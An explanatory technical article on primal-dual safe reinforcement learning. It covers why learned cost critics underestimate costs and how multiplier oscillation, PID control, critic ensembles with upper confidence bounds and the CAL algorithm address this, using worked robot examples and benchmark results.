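# Pessimistic cost estimation in primal-dual safe reinforcement learning

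## Constrained reinforcement learning, the Lagrange multiplier and the cost critic

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot's controller, by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment returns a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, a cost, which the environment returns whenever something unsafe happens. The agent must collect as much reward as possible while keeping its total cost, on average, below a fixed threshold. Primal-dual methods, a common way of enforcing the threshold, penalise each unit of cost and increase the penalty whenever the estimated cost is too high. If the estimate is too low, the penalty is also too low, and the agent exceeds the threshold. Pessimistic cost estimation guards against this by deliberately using a cost estimate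 higher than the best guess.

An engineer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every collision. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments, compares this to a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each crash. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei add that nobody can work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training starts. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a penalty may stop the agent from learning anything. In constrained reinforcement learning, the engineer picks the acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the penalty until the agent meets that rate.

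Constrained reinforcement learning still requires someone to write the cost function, and critics of the approach object that a badly written one only moves the design problem from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that techniques for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. Pessimism guards against errors in predicting the cost, but it can't fix a cost function that penalizes the wrong events.

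### The constrained problem

For example, a robot might drive around a cluttered floor from one goal to the next in episodes of 1,000 steps. Each step in which it touches something it should avoid has a cost of 1, every other step has a cost of 0, and the expected total cost of an episode must not exceed 25. Ray and colleagues used these settings, which allow unsafe contact in at most 2.5% of steps on average.

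The standard model for such a task is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It has a set of states (where the robot and the obstacles are), a set of actions (how to drive the wheels), and the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. It also has a reward function r, a non-negative cost function c, a discount factor γ and the threshold d. The discount factor is a number slightly below 1, often 0.99, that reduces the weight of rewards and costs with each step into the future. A policy π gives the probability that the agent takes each action in a given state. This formulation has been stable for years, and *SGPC* (2026), a recent method, also uses it.

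Two quantities summarise how well a policy does. Q_r(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Q_c(s, a) is the same sum for costs. With E for the average over the states and actions that the policy produces, the problem reads:

maximise E[Q_r(s, a)] over π, subject to E[Q_c(s, a)] ≤ d

A limit of 25 per episode can't be compared directly with Q_c, because the limit applies to an undiscounted sum of costs and Q_c estimates a discounted one. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) converts the limit by dividing the permitted rate per step by 1 − γ, which assumes that unsafe events occur evenly over time. For the robot, the permitted rate is 0.025 per step and 1 − γ is 0.01, so an episode cost of 25 corresponds to a discounted prediction of 2.5.

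### One primal step and one dual step

The primal-dual approach folds the constraint into the objective by means of a Lagrange multiplier λ, the price of a unit of cost:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of E[Q_r(s, a) − λ(Q_c(s, a) − d)]

If a policy costs more than d, the bracket is positive, and the minimisation can make the whole expression as bad as it likes by raising λ. If the policy costs less than d, the minimisation does best with λ at zero. Only policies that respect the threshold can therefore come out well. Solving this exactly is out of reach for a robot with continuous states, so algorithms alternate between small improvements of the policy (the primal step) and small adjustments of λ (the dual step). *CSPO* (2026) gives the classical dual step as

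λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

where J_c is the policy's expected cost and η is a step size.

Suppose the robot has two ways of driving. Over a whole episode, a shortcut through the clutter earns a reward of 20 and incurs a cost of 40, while a detour earns 14 and incurs a cost of 10. The policy takes the shortcut with probability p, so its expected reward is 14 + 6p and its expected cost is 10 + 30p. Initially, λ = 0.1 and p = 0.8, so the expected cost is 34.

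In the primal step, switching from the detour to the shortcut adds 6 in reward and 30 in cost. With the Lagrange multiplier at 0.1, the net gain is 6 − 0.1 × 30 = 3. Because this is positive, the algorithm makes the shortcut more likely. With a step size of 0.02, the shortcut's probability p rises by 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 to 0.86, and the expected cost rises to 35.8.

The dual step compares that cost with the threshold. The cost exceeds it by 10.8, so with η = 0.01 the multiplier rises from 0.1 to 0.208. With the new multiplier, the shortcut's net value is 6 − 0.208 × 30 = −0.24, and the next primal step makes the shortcut slightly less likely. The process is in equilibrium at λ = 0.2 and p = 0.5, where the expected cost is exactly 25 and the expected reward is 17.

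The multiplier keeps rising as long as the cost is above 25, so it is well above 0.2 by the time p has fallen to 0.5, and p keeps falling. Such swings are common in practice. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 algorithms, including PPO-Lag, which adds a multiplier to the widely used PPO algorithm, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which calculates its penalty from scratch at every update. PPO-Lag spent more of its training far above the threshold than CPO did, and also more of it far below. The swings were smaller when the multiplier update also responded to the running sum and the trend of the violation, as a PID controller does.

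### How a cost critic learns

The worked example treated the expected cost as known. A real algorithm has to estimate it, usually with a cost critic, which is a neural network that predicts Q_c from a state and an action. *Safety Modulation* (2025) describes the cost critic as the counterpart of the reward critic, with costs and rewards as parallel feedback from the environment.

The critic could wait for an episode to end and add up what happened. Most off-policy algorithms use bootstrapping instead, which builds the training target for one prediction out of another prediction:

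target = c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)

Here c is the cost of the step just taken, s′ is the next state, and a′ is an action that the current policy would take there. Suppose the robot hits an obstacle, so c = 1, and the critic predicts 2.0 for the next state. With γ = 0.99, the target is 2.98. If the critic predicted 2.5 for the present state, training moves that prediction towards 2.98. In practice, a slowly updated copy of the critic supplies the 2.0, so that the target does not shift with every update.

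Bootstrapping lets the critic learn from single steps, but it also passes errors back to earlier states. If the critic underestimates the next state's cost by 0.4, the target is about 0.4 too low, and most of that error carries over to the prediction for the current state. In primal-dual training these errors tend to be underestimates, because the policy favours actions whose predicted cost happens to be too low.

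The critic's error depends a good deal on where its data come from. On-policy methods learn only from steps that the current policy has just taken. Ray and colleagues trained their two simpler robots this way for 10 million steps, in batches of 30,000, and their four-legged robot needed 100 million. Off-policy methods store old steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly, so they need far fewer steps in the environment. But earlier policies gathered much of that data, so the buffer may barely cover the actions of the current policy, whose cost the critic must predict. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift.

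Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most primal-dual methods are on-policy for this reason. Ray and colleagues had already noted a drawback of this choice, which is that an algorithm without a replay buffer has to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

### Why a small cost error matters more than a reward error

A reward critic can be badly wrong and still useful. If it reports every reward 6 too low, the shortcut still beats the detour by 6 and the primal step does not change at all. If it doubles every reward, the multiplier settles at 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the robot still ends up at p = 0.5 with a cost of 25. Wu and colleagues put the general point as one about ranking: reward estimates help as long as they keep the actions in the right order. (With many actions to choose from, a distorted scale can still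 tilt the choice between them, so this is a rule of thumb.)

The dual step, by contrast, compares the cost estimate with a fixed threshold. If the robot's true expected cost is 28 but the critic's estimate is 22, the multiplier falls by 0.03 when it should rise by 0.03. The next primal step then uses a multiplier that has moved in the wrong direction. Wu and colleagues stress that the best multiplier depends abruptly on the estimate. For a fixed policy, the best λ is infinite if the estimated cost exceeds the threshold and zero if it does not, so an error that moves the estimate across the threshold switches the best λ from one extreme to the other.

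A persistent error in the critic does lasting damage. If the critic underestimates every cost by 6, the multiplier stops changing when the *estimated* cost is 25, which happens at p = 0.7, where the true cost is 31. Training appears to have converged, but the robot stays 24% over its safety threshold. If the critic instead overestimates every cost by 6, the robot settles at p = 0.3 with a true cost of 19. This meets the safety threshold but lowers the reward from 17 to 15.8, a loss of about 7%.

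That asymmetry is the case for pessimism, which means estimating high for cost and low for reward. But if the critic overstates every cost by 20, even the pure detour has an estimated cost of 30, so no available policy seems acceptable and λ rises without limit. A robot that could stand still would end up doing so. Not everyone in the field considers low estimates the main danger. *Safety Modulation* adds a regularisation term to its cost critic specifically to prevent overestimates of future risk.

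How much to add to the estimate depends on the kind of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. If the robot has rarely visited one corner of the floor, the critic's estimate for that corner is close to a guess, and more visits would improve it. Researchers often gauge this uncertainty with an ensemble of critics trained on the same task from different starting weights, because their predictions tend to differ most where data are scarce.

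Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcomes. Some obstacles move and the layout changes between episodes, so a policy with an average cost of 25 may incur 5 in one episode and 60 in another, however accurately the critic estimates the average. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) therefore writes the cumulative cost as a random variable with mean Q_c. A designer who wants to limit high-cost episodes can instead constrain a quantity such as the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes.

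### What the experiments measure, and on which tasks

Whether pessimism helps depends partly on which violations one counts. Test cost is what the learned policy incurs in separate evaluation episodes. Training cost can differ from it, and is what the agent incurs while gathering data, which for a physical robot means real collisions. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* treats d as applying to both, and notes that on-policy methods meet this requirement naturally while off-policy methods do not.

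To measure safety during training, Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps taken. For the robot, it should be 0.025 or less. They acknowledge that a run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one. They also rank any agent that exceeds the threshold at the end of training below every agent that stays within it, regardless of reward.

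The third thing to track is sample efficiency, the number of environment steps a method needs. It also matters for safety, because a robot that stayed exactly at its threshold for 10 million steps would still spend 250,000 of them in unsafe contact.

Most of the evidence comes from two families of simulated tasks. Safety Gym has three robots (Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo) and three tasks: reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box. The obstacles are dangerous zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving "gremlins", and the layout changes randomly each episode. A task name such as PointGoal1 gives the robot, the task and the level of difficulty. Safety-Gymnasium, the successor that Ji and colleagues built on maintained software, adds robots and tasks.

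Multipliers work on these tasks, but not reliably. Across the 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, Ray and colleagues found that adding a multiplier to PPO cut the average violation to under 3% of plain PPO's, but also cut the reward to about a quarter. CPO's average violation was 59% of plain PPO's. In Ji and colleagues' later comparison, PPO-Lag finished above the cost threshold on 6 of 20 navigation tasks. On one of these, PointGoal1, which closely resembles the running example, its cost was 1.5 times the threshold.

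The other family of tasks comes from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Simulated animals and humanoids earn reward for running fast but must stay within a speed limit. On these tasks, which involve less randomness, all the safe algorithms Ji and colleagues tested kept their average cost within the threshold.

Thresholds in the velocity tasks are not comparable from paper to paper, so a result "within the threshold" can meet a strict requirement in one paper and a loose one in another. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets the threshold at 25, as in the navigation tasks. Wu and colleagues use speed as the cost and set the threshold at half the speed that an unconstrained PPO agent reaches after a million steps. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) uses thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75% of an unconstrained agent's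 cost.

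## Why learned cost estimates come out too low

Random errors in a cost critic make its estimates too low on average for the actions the policy chooses, because training favors actions with low predicted costs, and those predictions are more likely to be underestimates.

### The lowest of several noisy predictions

Suppose the critic's prediction Q̂_c equals the true cost Q_c plus an error that averages zero. Wu and colleagues, who credit the result to Thrun and Schwartz (1993), state what follows when the policy minimises the prediction:

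E[min Q̂_c(s, a)] ≤ min Q_c(s, a)

Among the actions a available in state s, the lowest predicted cost is, on average, at or below the lowest true cost. This is because the lowest prediction can never exceed the prediction for the action with the lowest true cost, and that prediction is right on average. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the same effect makes reward estimates too high, because the policy picks the maximum.

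Suppose the robot has four actions, each with a true expected cost of 26, and the threshold is 25. The critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the four predictions is on average 1.03 standard deviations below the true value, at about 23.9. If the policy takes the action with the lowest prediction, the estimated cost is on average 1.1 below the threshold, while the true cost is 1 above it. With a step size of 0.01, λ then falls by about 0.01 when it should rise by 0.01. This error is common because the lowest prediction is below 25 in 77% of draws.

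The bias grows with the number of actions and the amount of noise. With ten actions the lowest prediction averages 22.9, and with four actions and half the noise it averages 24.97, just under the threshold. If one action has a much lower true cost than the rest, it nearly always has the lowest prediction, and the bias almost disappears. The bias also disappears if the critic makes the same error on all four actions. Neural networks tend to make similar errors on similar actions, so the bias in practice is somewhat smaller than in this example.

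A primal-dual policy weighs reward as well as cost. Suppose the four actions have equal true rewards and the reward critic's errors also have a standard deviation of 2. At λ = 0.2, reward errors decide most choices, and the predicted cost of the chosen action averages 25.6, which is still above the threshold. At λ = 2, cost errors decide most choices, and the average drops to 24.2. On this calculation, the bias is worst when the penalty is high, which is usually after the agent has been over its limit for a while.

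### How a small error builds up

Q-learning, an older family of methods, computes the minimum explicitly when it builds a training target. Most current algorithms instead train a policy to find good actions. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) apply the argument from the 2018 paper on TD3, an off-policy algorithm, to this case.

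The argument compares two small updates of the same policy, one guided by the true costs and one guided by the critic's predictions. The critic-guided policy has the lower *predicted* cost, because its update minimised that prediction, but the truth-guided policy has the lower *true* cost. So if the critic's predictions are right on average for the truth-guided policy, its prediction for the critic-guided policy can't be too high, and will usually be too low. Training then continues from the critic-guided policy.

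Bootstrapping spreads the error to other states. Suppose each backup (one use of a prediction to build the target for another) lowers the target by a constant δ. The error e then approaches a value that satisfies e = δ + γe, which gives e = δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per backup grows to 0.10 after ten backups and 0.63 after a hundred, and approaches 1. The robot's limit of 25 per episode corresponds to a discounted prediction of 2.5. If predictions were too low by 1, λ would stop rising at a true discounted cost of 3.5, or 35 unsafe steps per episode. This calculation is an illustration, not a result from either paper, and it describes a bad case in which every backup errs by the same amount in the same direction.

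A slowly changing policy should reduce the underestimation, although this too is an inference. Each update moves the policy only slightly towards the actions with the lowest predicted cost, so it picks up only part of the bias of a full minimum. The critic also keeps training, and if its errors change faster than the policy can follow, many of them average out. One standard remedy for the bias is to evaluate the chosen action with a separate value function. Gao and colleagues note that this can't fully remove the bias when the policy changes slowly, because the two functions then stay similar.

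Off-policy algorithms already guard against the opposite error, overestimating rewards. TD3 trains two reward critics and builds its targets from the lower of the two predictions. SAC-Lag, which adds a multiplier to the off-policy algorithm Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), also has two reward critics, but the version that *SGPC* describes has only one cost critic, so its cost estimates have no comparable protection.

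Experience corrects some underestimates. When the policy moves towards an action that wrongly appears safe, the agent incurs the cost, and the new data raise the prediction. But each such correction requires real unsafe events. When a cost is overestimated, the policy avoids the action, which, as Gao and colleagues note, limits how far the error spreads. Avoiding the action may also leave the error uncorrected, which loses some reward but does not reduce safety.

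### What researchers have measured

Wu and colleagues tested SAC-Lag's cost estimates during training by running the current policy for 100 test episodes and comparing the average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. On both of their example tasks, the estimate was far too low and the agent did poorly at meeting its constraint.

Gao and colleagues used 1,000 episodes and tested two other algorithms, CPO and PID-Lagrangian, which adjusts the multiplier with a method from control engineering. They compared predictions for various states with the true values and found that the predictions were consistently and significantly too low across several environments. Both groups present the gap as curves over training, so their evidence shows the direction of the bias more clearly than its size.

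The number of episodes matters because episode costs vary widely. When *SGPC* tested trained SAC-Lag policies on PointGoal1, the cost averaged 21.3 per episode with a standard deviation of 24.4. The standard error of the average is therefore about 2.4 over 100 episodes and about 0.8 over 1,000. Noise of this size can shift single points on a curve, but it can't keep a whole curve below zero.

*SGPC* notes that its own method compares an average of critic predictions over stored states with an average of episode costs. These averages cover different states and different lengths of remaining time, so their difference is not a clean measure of critic error. In the velocity tasks, however, this mismatch would probably make an accurate critic appear to overestimate cost, the opposite of the underestimation found. Agents start each episode slowly and incur no cost at first, so the measured cost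 from the start is lower than the cost from a state in mid-run.

### Critics that take no minimum

The minimisation argument applies better to SAC-Lag than to CPO and PID-Lagrangian, the two algorithms that Gao and colleagues measured. Those two are usually on-policy, and their critics' training targets don't select a minimum. The policy still moves towards actions with a low predicted cost, but the next batch is collected with the new policy and records the actual costs of those actions. Something else probably lowers the estimates too. The candidates below are conjectures based on how critics learn, not findings of Gao and colleagues.

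Learned cost estimates may be too low because unsafe events are rare. A batch of 30,000 steps contains 30 episodes of 1,000 steps. If a serious pile-up happens in 2% of episodes, 55% of batches contain none, and a critic learning from those batches has no data from which to learn to predict one. Batches that contain a pile-up should push the estimates too high, so rarity better explains why estimates are low most of the time than why they are low on average.

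A critic's first errors are also nearly all underestimates, because a new network usually predicts values close to zero and costs are never negative. If the robot's true discounted cost is 2.5 everywhere and the critic learns purely by bootstrapping from zero, its prediction is still only about 1.6 after a hundred complete rounds of backups. On-policy methods usually shorten this delay by mixing in costs observed over many steps. The underestimation from this source should fade as training goes on.

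Critics may also lag behind the policy. As an agent learns to move faster, its costs rise, and a critic fitted partly to its earlier behaviour predicts too little cost. Once the multiplier is large enough to bring costs down, the same lag makes predictions too high. Lag therefore can't explain predictions that stay too low while costs are falling.

The choice of remedy depends on why the estimates are too low. Many pessimistic methods raise the cost estimate in proportion to the disagreement within an ensemble of critics. If all the critics start near zero or miss the same rare event, their estimates are similar but all too low, so this correction adds almost nothing. Gao and colleagues add an extra cost near stored unsafe states, which doesn't depend on disagreement.

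### The rival explanation: a multiplier that oscillates

Some researchers mainly blame the multiplier, λ. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best λ for a fixed policy switches abruptly at the threshold even when the cost estimate is exact. Gradient updates change λ more gradually, but they can still oscillate because the policy and the multiplier keep reacting to each other. According to *SGPC*, when a policy near the limit becomes safe, λ falls, the reward term dominates, and the policy drifts back over the limit.

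This is easy to see with the robot that chooses between a shortcut and a detour, because its expected cost is known exactly. With the same two updates as before, the cost peaks at 35.8, falls to 14.1 eight updates later and rises to 33.4 after another seven. Over this cycle, the cost is above the limit of 25 after eight of the 15 updates, but it averages 24.7.

If λ returns to its old value after a cycle, the costs above and below the limit must have balanced, so the average cost over the cycle equals the limit. Holding λ at zero when it would otherwise go negative can only lower that average. Pure oscillation therefore breaks the limit about half the time but keeps the long-run average at or below it. A critic that underestimates every cost by 6 raises the whole cycle, bringing the average to around 31. If the average stays above the limit long after λ has had time to rise, that suggests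 biased estimates, or at least something other than oscillation.

PID control treats the swings as an engineer would treat a thermostat that overshoots. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel introduced the method, PID-Lagrangian, in 2020. The ordinary dual step adds up past violations, which makes it slow to react and slow to stop. A PID controller adds two terms:

λ = max(0, K_I × (sum of past violations) + K_P × (current violation) + K_D × (latest rise in cost))

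The three K's are constants that the engineer tunes. When the robot's cost is 35.8, the ordinary multiplier is 0.208, and a proportional term with K_P = 0.01 immediately adds 0.108. This lowers the net value of the shortcut from −0.24 to −3.48, so the policy turns back much faster. The extra term shrinks to zero as the cost approaches the limit of 25, so the penalty is already lower when the robot reaches that limit.

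Yu and colleagues report results for PID control with PPO, an on-policy method, on HASARD. In this benchmark, agents act on first-person camera images in six tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. PPO with an ordinary multiplier exceeded its cost budget in 15 of the 18 settings, once by 95%. With PID control, and without a higher cost estimate, it exceeded the budget in nine, never by more than about 5%, and earned more reward in all 18. The baseline figures come from archived runs, and the plotted comparisons use only three runs per method, but the pattern is very consistent.

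Off-policy results are less encouraging. In *SGPC*'s tests on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, SAC-Lag finished above the limit on four tasks and its PID version on three. For TD3, the counts were three and two. PID control changes only how λ is updated. Policy updates still use the cost critic to determine which actions become more likely, so a better controller can't correct errors in the critic's estimates.

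### Three redesigns from 2026

Structural Dual Adaptation, Yu and colleagues' own method, replaces the gradual dual step with a direct calculation from a batch of complete trajectories. It computes the batch's average cost c, and a second average m that gives more weight to trajectories with a high reward after the penalty. Between its lower and upper limits, λ then satisfies

λ/β = c + m − d

where β controls how strongly λ responds. The SAC version also takes these costs from recent episodes instead of from a critic, so an underestimating critic can't mislead the dual step (though the policy update still relies on it). The critics are ordinary ones with no upward adjustment.

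The multiplier still behaves somewhat like a pessimistic one. If every trajectory has the same cost, m equals c, and the penalty starts once the cost exceeds half the limit. The table gives Yu and colleagues' figures over all of training for two velocity tasks with a cost limit of 25.

| Task | Method | Updates above the limit | Average excess | Average change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | PPO-Lag | 38.7% | 3.25 | 0.0075 |
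| Ant | Structural Dual Adaptation | 6.7% | 0.18 | 0.0865 |
| Walker2d | PPO-Lag | 41.7% | 4.90 | 0.0115 |
| Walker2d | Structural Dual Adaptation | 13.0% | 1.41 | 0.1154 |

PPO-Lag's shares, a little under half, are about what oscillation around the limit would produce. The new method's multiplier moves about ten times as much per update, so large changes in λ are not harmful in themselves, but it seems to matter whether they come in time.

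Starting the penalty early accounts for part of the gain on Ant. When the penalty began only around the limit, the cost was above the limit in 52.9% of updates. Starting it at a fixed point of half the limit cut this to 24.8%, and the full method cut it to 6.7%. The fixed early start helped little on Swimmer, where the three figures were 77.9%, 74.1% and 27.1%. The experiments show that a better multiplier rule can prevent most violations without better critics. It is unclear whether steadier updates alone would do so, because the method also builds in a safety margin.

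The same paper's off-policy baseline, SAC-Lag, looks more like a case of bias. It ended on HalfCheetah at a mean cost of 43.7 with a standard deviation of only 1.3 across five runs, so every run finished well above the limit of 25. A multiplier that was still rising when training stopped could produce the same result. *SGPC* reports a mean cost of 195.3 for the same algorithm on the same task, with a standard deviation of 389.3. Those figures are almost exactly what would result if one run in five broke the speed limit on nearly every step and the others almost never did. The algorithm seems to have failed differently in the two papers, which the mean costs alone don't show.

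*SGPC*'s method changes the policy update. For each stored state, it samples small variations of the policy's action (15 in the locomotion tasks, 63 in navigation) and looks for one with a smaller predicted violation. If it finds one, it trains the policy towards that action. A second multiplier controls the strength of this correction. This multiplier does not fall when the policy becomes safe, so the correction returns at full strength if the policy becomes unsafe again.

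This search picks the best of dozens of predictions, and that kind of selection produces underestimates. To reduce the effect, the design penalises large changes to the action and ignores differences between predictions that are already below the limit. It also shifts the predictions in the search by the gap between the critic's average and the cost measured in the current epoch. The shift raises the predictions when the critic is too low and lowers them when it is too high, so it is a correction rather than pessimism. However, the ordinary multiplier λ responds to the predicted cost of the *improved* action, while the agent carries out the original one. This should make λ too low, and the second multiplier has to compensate.

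Across the eight tasks, neither version of the method averaged a cost above 15.6, well under the limit of 25. On PointGoal1, the SAC version lowered the cost from SAC-Lag's 21.3 to 12.6 and raised the reward from 20.6 to 25.6. On CarGoal1, it halved the cost to 13.0, but the reward fell from 34.8 to 31.8, which suggests that the policy could have earned more reward by using more of its cost allowance.

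The third method, ALGD, starts from a different diagnosis. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, attribute the instability mainly to the shape of the Lagrangian, which has many local peaks and dips when neural networks supply its terms. They also name inaccurate cost estimates as a reason why λ drifts. Their policy is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action over several steps and can represent several separate good actions at once. To smooth the objective they use an augmented Lagrangian, in which the effective weight on cost is

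max(0, λ + ρ(Q_c − d))

This reacts to the current violation much as a PID controller's proportional term does, but it takes the violation from the critic's estimate. With ρ = 1, the value Cheng and colleagues use, if the critic's estimate is 2 too low, a true excess of 1 looks like a shortfall of 1, and the weight becomes λ − 1 instead of λ + 1.

ALGD trains six cost critics and uses their average, without adding anything for uncertainty. Averaging still reduces the minimisation bias because it reduces the noise. In the example with four actions, if the six critics' errors were independent, averaging would reduce the standard deviation from 2 to 0.82. The lowest prediction would then average 25.2, and λ would move in the right direction without any pessimism. The real gain is smaller because critics that learn from the same data share many of their errors.

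Cheng and colleagues report that ALGD met its cost limits on every task they tested, and that it learned stably even with a single cost critic. They gave SAC-Lag six critics as well, and ALGD still outperformed it throughout. Adding an augmented Lagrangian to SAC brought no consistent improvement. They also report better results for ALGD than for CAL, Wu and colleagues' algorithm, which combines an augmented Lagrangian with an upper confidence bound on cost.

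## An upper confidence bound from several cost critics: the CAL algorithm

CAL (Conservative Augmented Lagrangian) extends SAC-Lag with an ensemble of cost critics and a quadratic penalty around the cost limit. The ensemble raises the cost estimate wherever the critics' estimates differ, and the penalty damps the policy's oscillation around the limit. Wu and colleagues designed them to work together. The raised estimate should keep the agent within the limit while the critics' estimates are uncertain, and a steadier policy should collect the data that reduces this uncertainty.

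### The bound

Wu and colleagues train an ensemble of E cost critics on the same data and replace the single prediction Q_c with an upper confidence bound (UCB):

Q_UCB(s, a) = (mean of the E predictions) + k × (their standard deviation)

The constant k sets how much of the critics' disagreement to add. The bound does not account for randomness in the outcomes. If an action costs 0 or 50 with equal probability and every critic has learned the expected cost, they all predict 25 and the bound is 25.

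Suppose four critics predict costs of 18, 22, 20 and 26 for the same action, and the limit d is 25. Their mean is 21.5 and their standard deviation is 2.96. With k = 0.5 the bound is 23.0, so the action looks acceptable. With k = 2 the bound is 27.4, so the action looks too costly, even though three of the four critics predict costs well under the limit. The bound reaches the limit when k is about 1.2.

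This calculation divides the sum of squared deviations by E, as Wu and colleagues' formula does. The public code (zifanwu, 2024, *CAL*) divides by E − 1, which makes the margin added for a given k about 15% larger with four critics. With that divisor, the two bounds become 23.2 and 28.3.

A larger k makes the bound more likely to cover the true cost. If the four critics' errors were independent and normally distributed with zero mean, the bound for any one action would be at or above the true cost 77% of the time with k = 0.5 and 98% with k = 2. Wu and colleagues use 0.5 for almost every task, so their bound is fairly mild.

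### Averaging and the added deviation

Averaging alone reduces underestimation, and the four-action example shows how much further adding the deviation reduces it. In that example, all four actions have a true cost of 26, the limit is 25, and a single critic's lowest estimate averages 23.9.

With four independent critics, the error of their mean has a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, and the lowest of the four actions' means averages 24.97, which halves the bias. The estimate is still below the limit in half of all draws, so λ moves in the wrong direction about half the time. Adding half a standard deviation raises the average to 25.7 and cuts the share of wrong moves to about one in six. This average is still slightly below the chosen action's true cost of 26, but it is on the correct side of the limit.

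Those figures assume that the critics' errors are independent. Averaging does not remove an error that the critics share, and a shared error does not increase their disagreement. The table repeats the calculation for three levels of shared error and gives the average estimate for the chosen action.

| Estimate | Independent errors | Half of the error variance shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
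| Mean of four critics | 24.97 | 24.4 | 23.9 |
| Mean plus 0.5 standard deviations | 25.7 | 24.9 | 23.9 |
| Mean plus 2 standard deviations | 27.5 | 26.4 | 23.9 |

When the critics share half of their error variance, k = 0.5 no longer brings the estimate above the limit, and when they share all of it, no value of k helps. Wu and colleagues do not report how strongly their critics' errors correlate, so engineers have to tune k by trial and error. A k that seems large may only be making up for disagreement between critics that understates the true uncertainty.

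### One round of training

CAL runs on top of SAC, and one round goes as follows.

1. The agent takes a step with its current policy and stores the state, action, reward, cost and next state in the replay buffer.
2. The algorithm draws a random batch of stored steps.
3. It trains each cost critic towards the cost of the stored step plus γ times a prediction for the next state. That prediction comes from the critic's own slowly updated copy.
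4. It trains two reward critics towards targets built from the lower of their two predictions, as SAC does.
5. It computes the bound for every step in the batch and averages it. From the average it calculates an effective penalty weight, max(0, λ − ρ(d − average bound)).
6. It updates the policy to increase predicted reward and randomness (SAC rewards a policy for staying random) and to reduce the bound, multiplied by the effective weight.
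7. It updates the multiplier to max(0, λ − η(d − average bound)).

The algorithm usually repeats steps 2 to 7 twenty times before the agent acts again.

The algorithm uses the bound only in the policy and multiplier updates. Each critic in step 3 learns from targets based on its own predictions, with nothing added. If the algorithm instead raised every target by 0.1, bootstrapping would make predictions 10 too high, which is four times the discounted limit of 2.5. With the bound outside the targets, the total addition is only k standard deviations. Separate targets probably also help the critics stay different, since a common target would pull them together.

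The bound leaves the critics themselves as biased as before. It compensates for their underestimates only to the extent that their estimates differ.

According to the instructions for *CAL*, the simulated Humanoid learns better with k = 0 and cost targets that use the highest of several critics' predictions. These settings put the pessimism inside the targets. But Wu and colleagues' paper lists k = 0.5 for Humanoid, so it is unclear which version produced the published curves.

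The multiplier update evaluates the bound at the *stored* actions, which earlier policies chose, while the policy update evaluates it at the current policy's actions. This may help, because the current policy did not pick the stored actions for their low predicted cost, so the value used to update λ should contain less of the minimisation bias. But that value also lags a little behind the current policy.

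The code sets a cost limit of 10 per 400-step Safety Gym episode, the same rate as 25 per 1,000 steps. It converts the limit to a discounted value of about 2.46 before comparing it with the critics' predictions.

### How pessimism shrinks the set of policies

If the bound is at least as high as the true cost, every policy whose bound is within the limit also has a true cost within the limit. But some safe policies have a bound above the limit, and the algorithm rules them out too. The best safe policy often has a true cost right at the limit, so even a small overestimate rules it out.

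The robot that chooses between a shortcut and a detour loses reward this way. With exact estimates, it takes the shortcut with probability p = 0.5 and earns a reward of 17. Suppose the critics' estimates are correct on average but vary from critic to critic with a standard deviation of 6. With k = 0.5, the bound is 3 above the true cost, so the robot settles at p = 0.4, with a cost of 22 and a reward of 16.4. With k = 2, the bound is 12 above the true cost, and the robot settles at p = 0.1, with a reward of 14.6.

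An engineer could shrink k as training goes on, but Wu and colleagues consider tuning k alone impractical because the margin also depends on the critics' disagreement, which is unstable. They try to reduce the disagreement itself. If the standard deviation of the critics' estimates in the example fell from 6 to 1, k = 0.5 would give a margin of 0.5, and the robot would recover nearly all of the lost reward.

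### The augmented Lagrangian as a damper

CAL's objective subtracts a quadratic term as well as the usual penalty. As long as λ/ρ is greater than d − Q_UCB, the policy maximises the expected value of

Q_r − λ(Q_UCB − d) − (ρ/2)(Q_UCB − d)²

where Q_UCB stands for the bound's average. Otherwise it maximises reward alone. Differentiating this with respect to the bound gives the effective weight in step 5. (Wu and colleagues write c for the coefficient ρ.)

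With four critic estimates of 18, 22, 20 and 26, λ = 1 and ρ = 10, the effective weight is zero at k = 0.5, because 1 − 10 × (25 − 23.0) is negative. At k = 2 it is 1 + 10 × 2.4, or about 25. Raising the bound from 23.0 to 27.4 therefore changes the policy objective from one that excludes cost to one dominated by it. With a step size of 0.01, the multiplier itself barely changes, falling by 0.02 at k = 0.5 and rising by 0.02 at k = 2.

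When the bound is over the limit, the penalty raises the effective weight above λ, which drives the policy back within the limit faster. When the bound is under the limit but λ is still high from an earlier violation, the penalty lowers the effective weight below λ, so the policy doesn't keep reducing cost unnecessarily.

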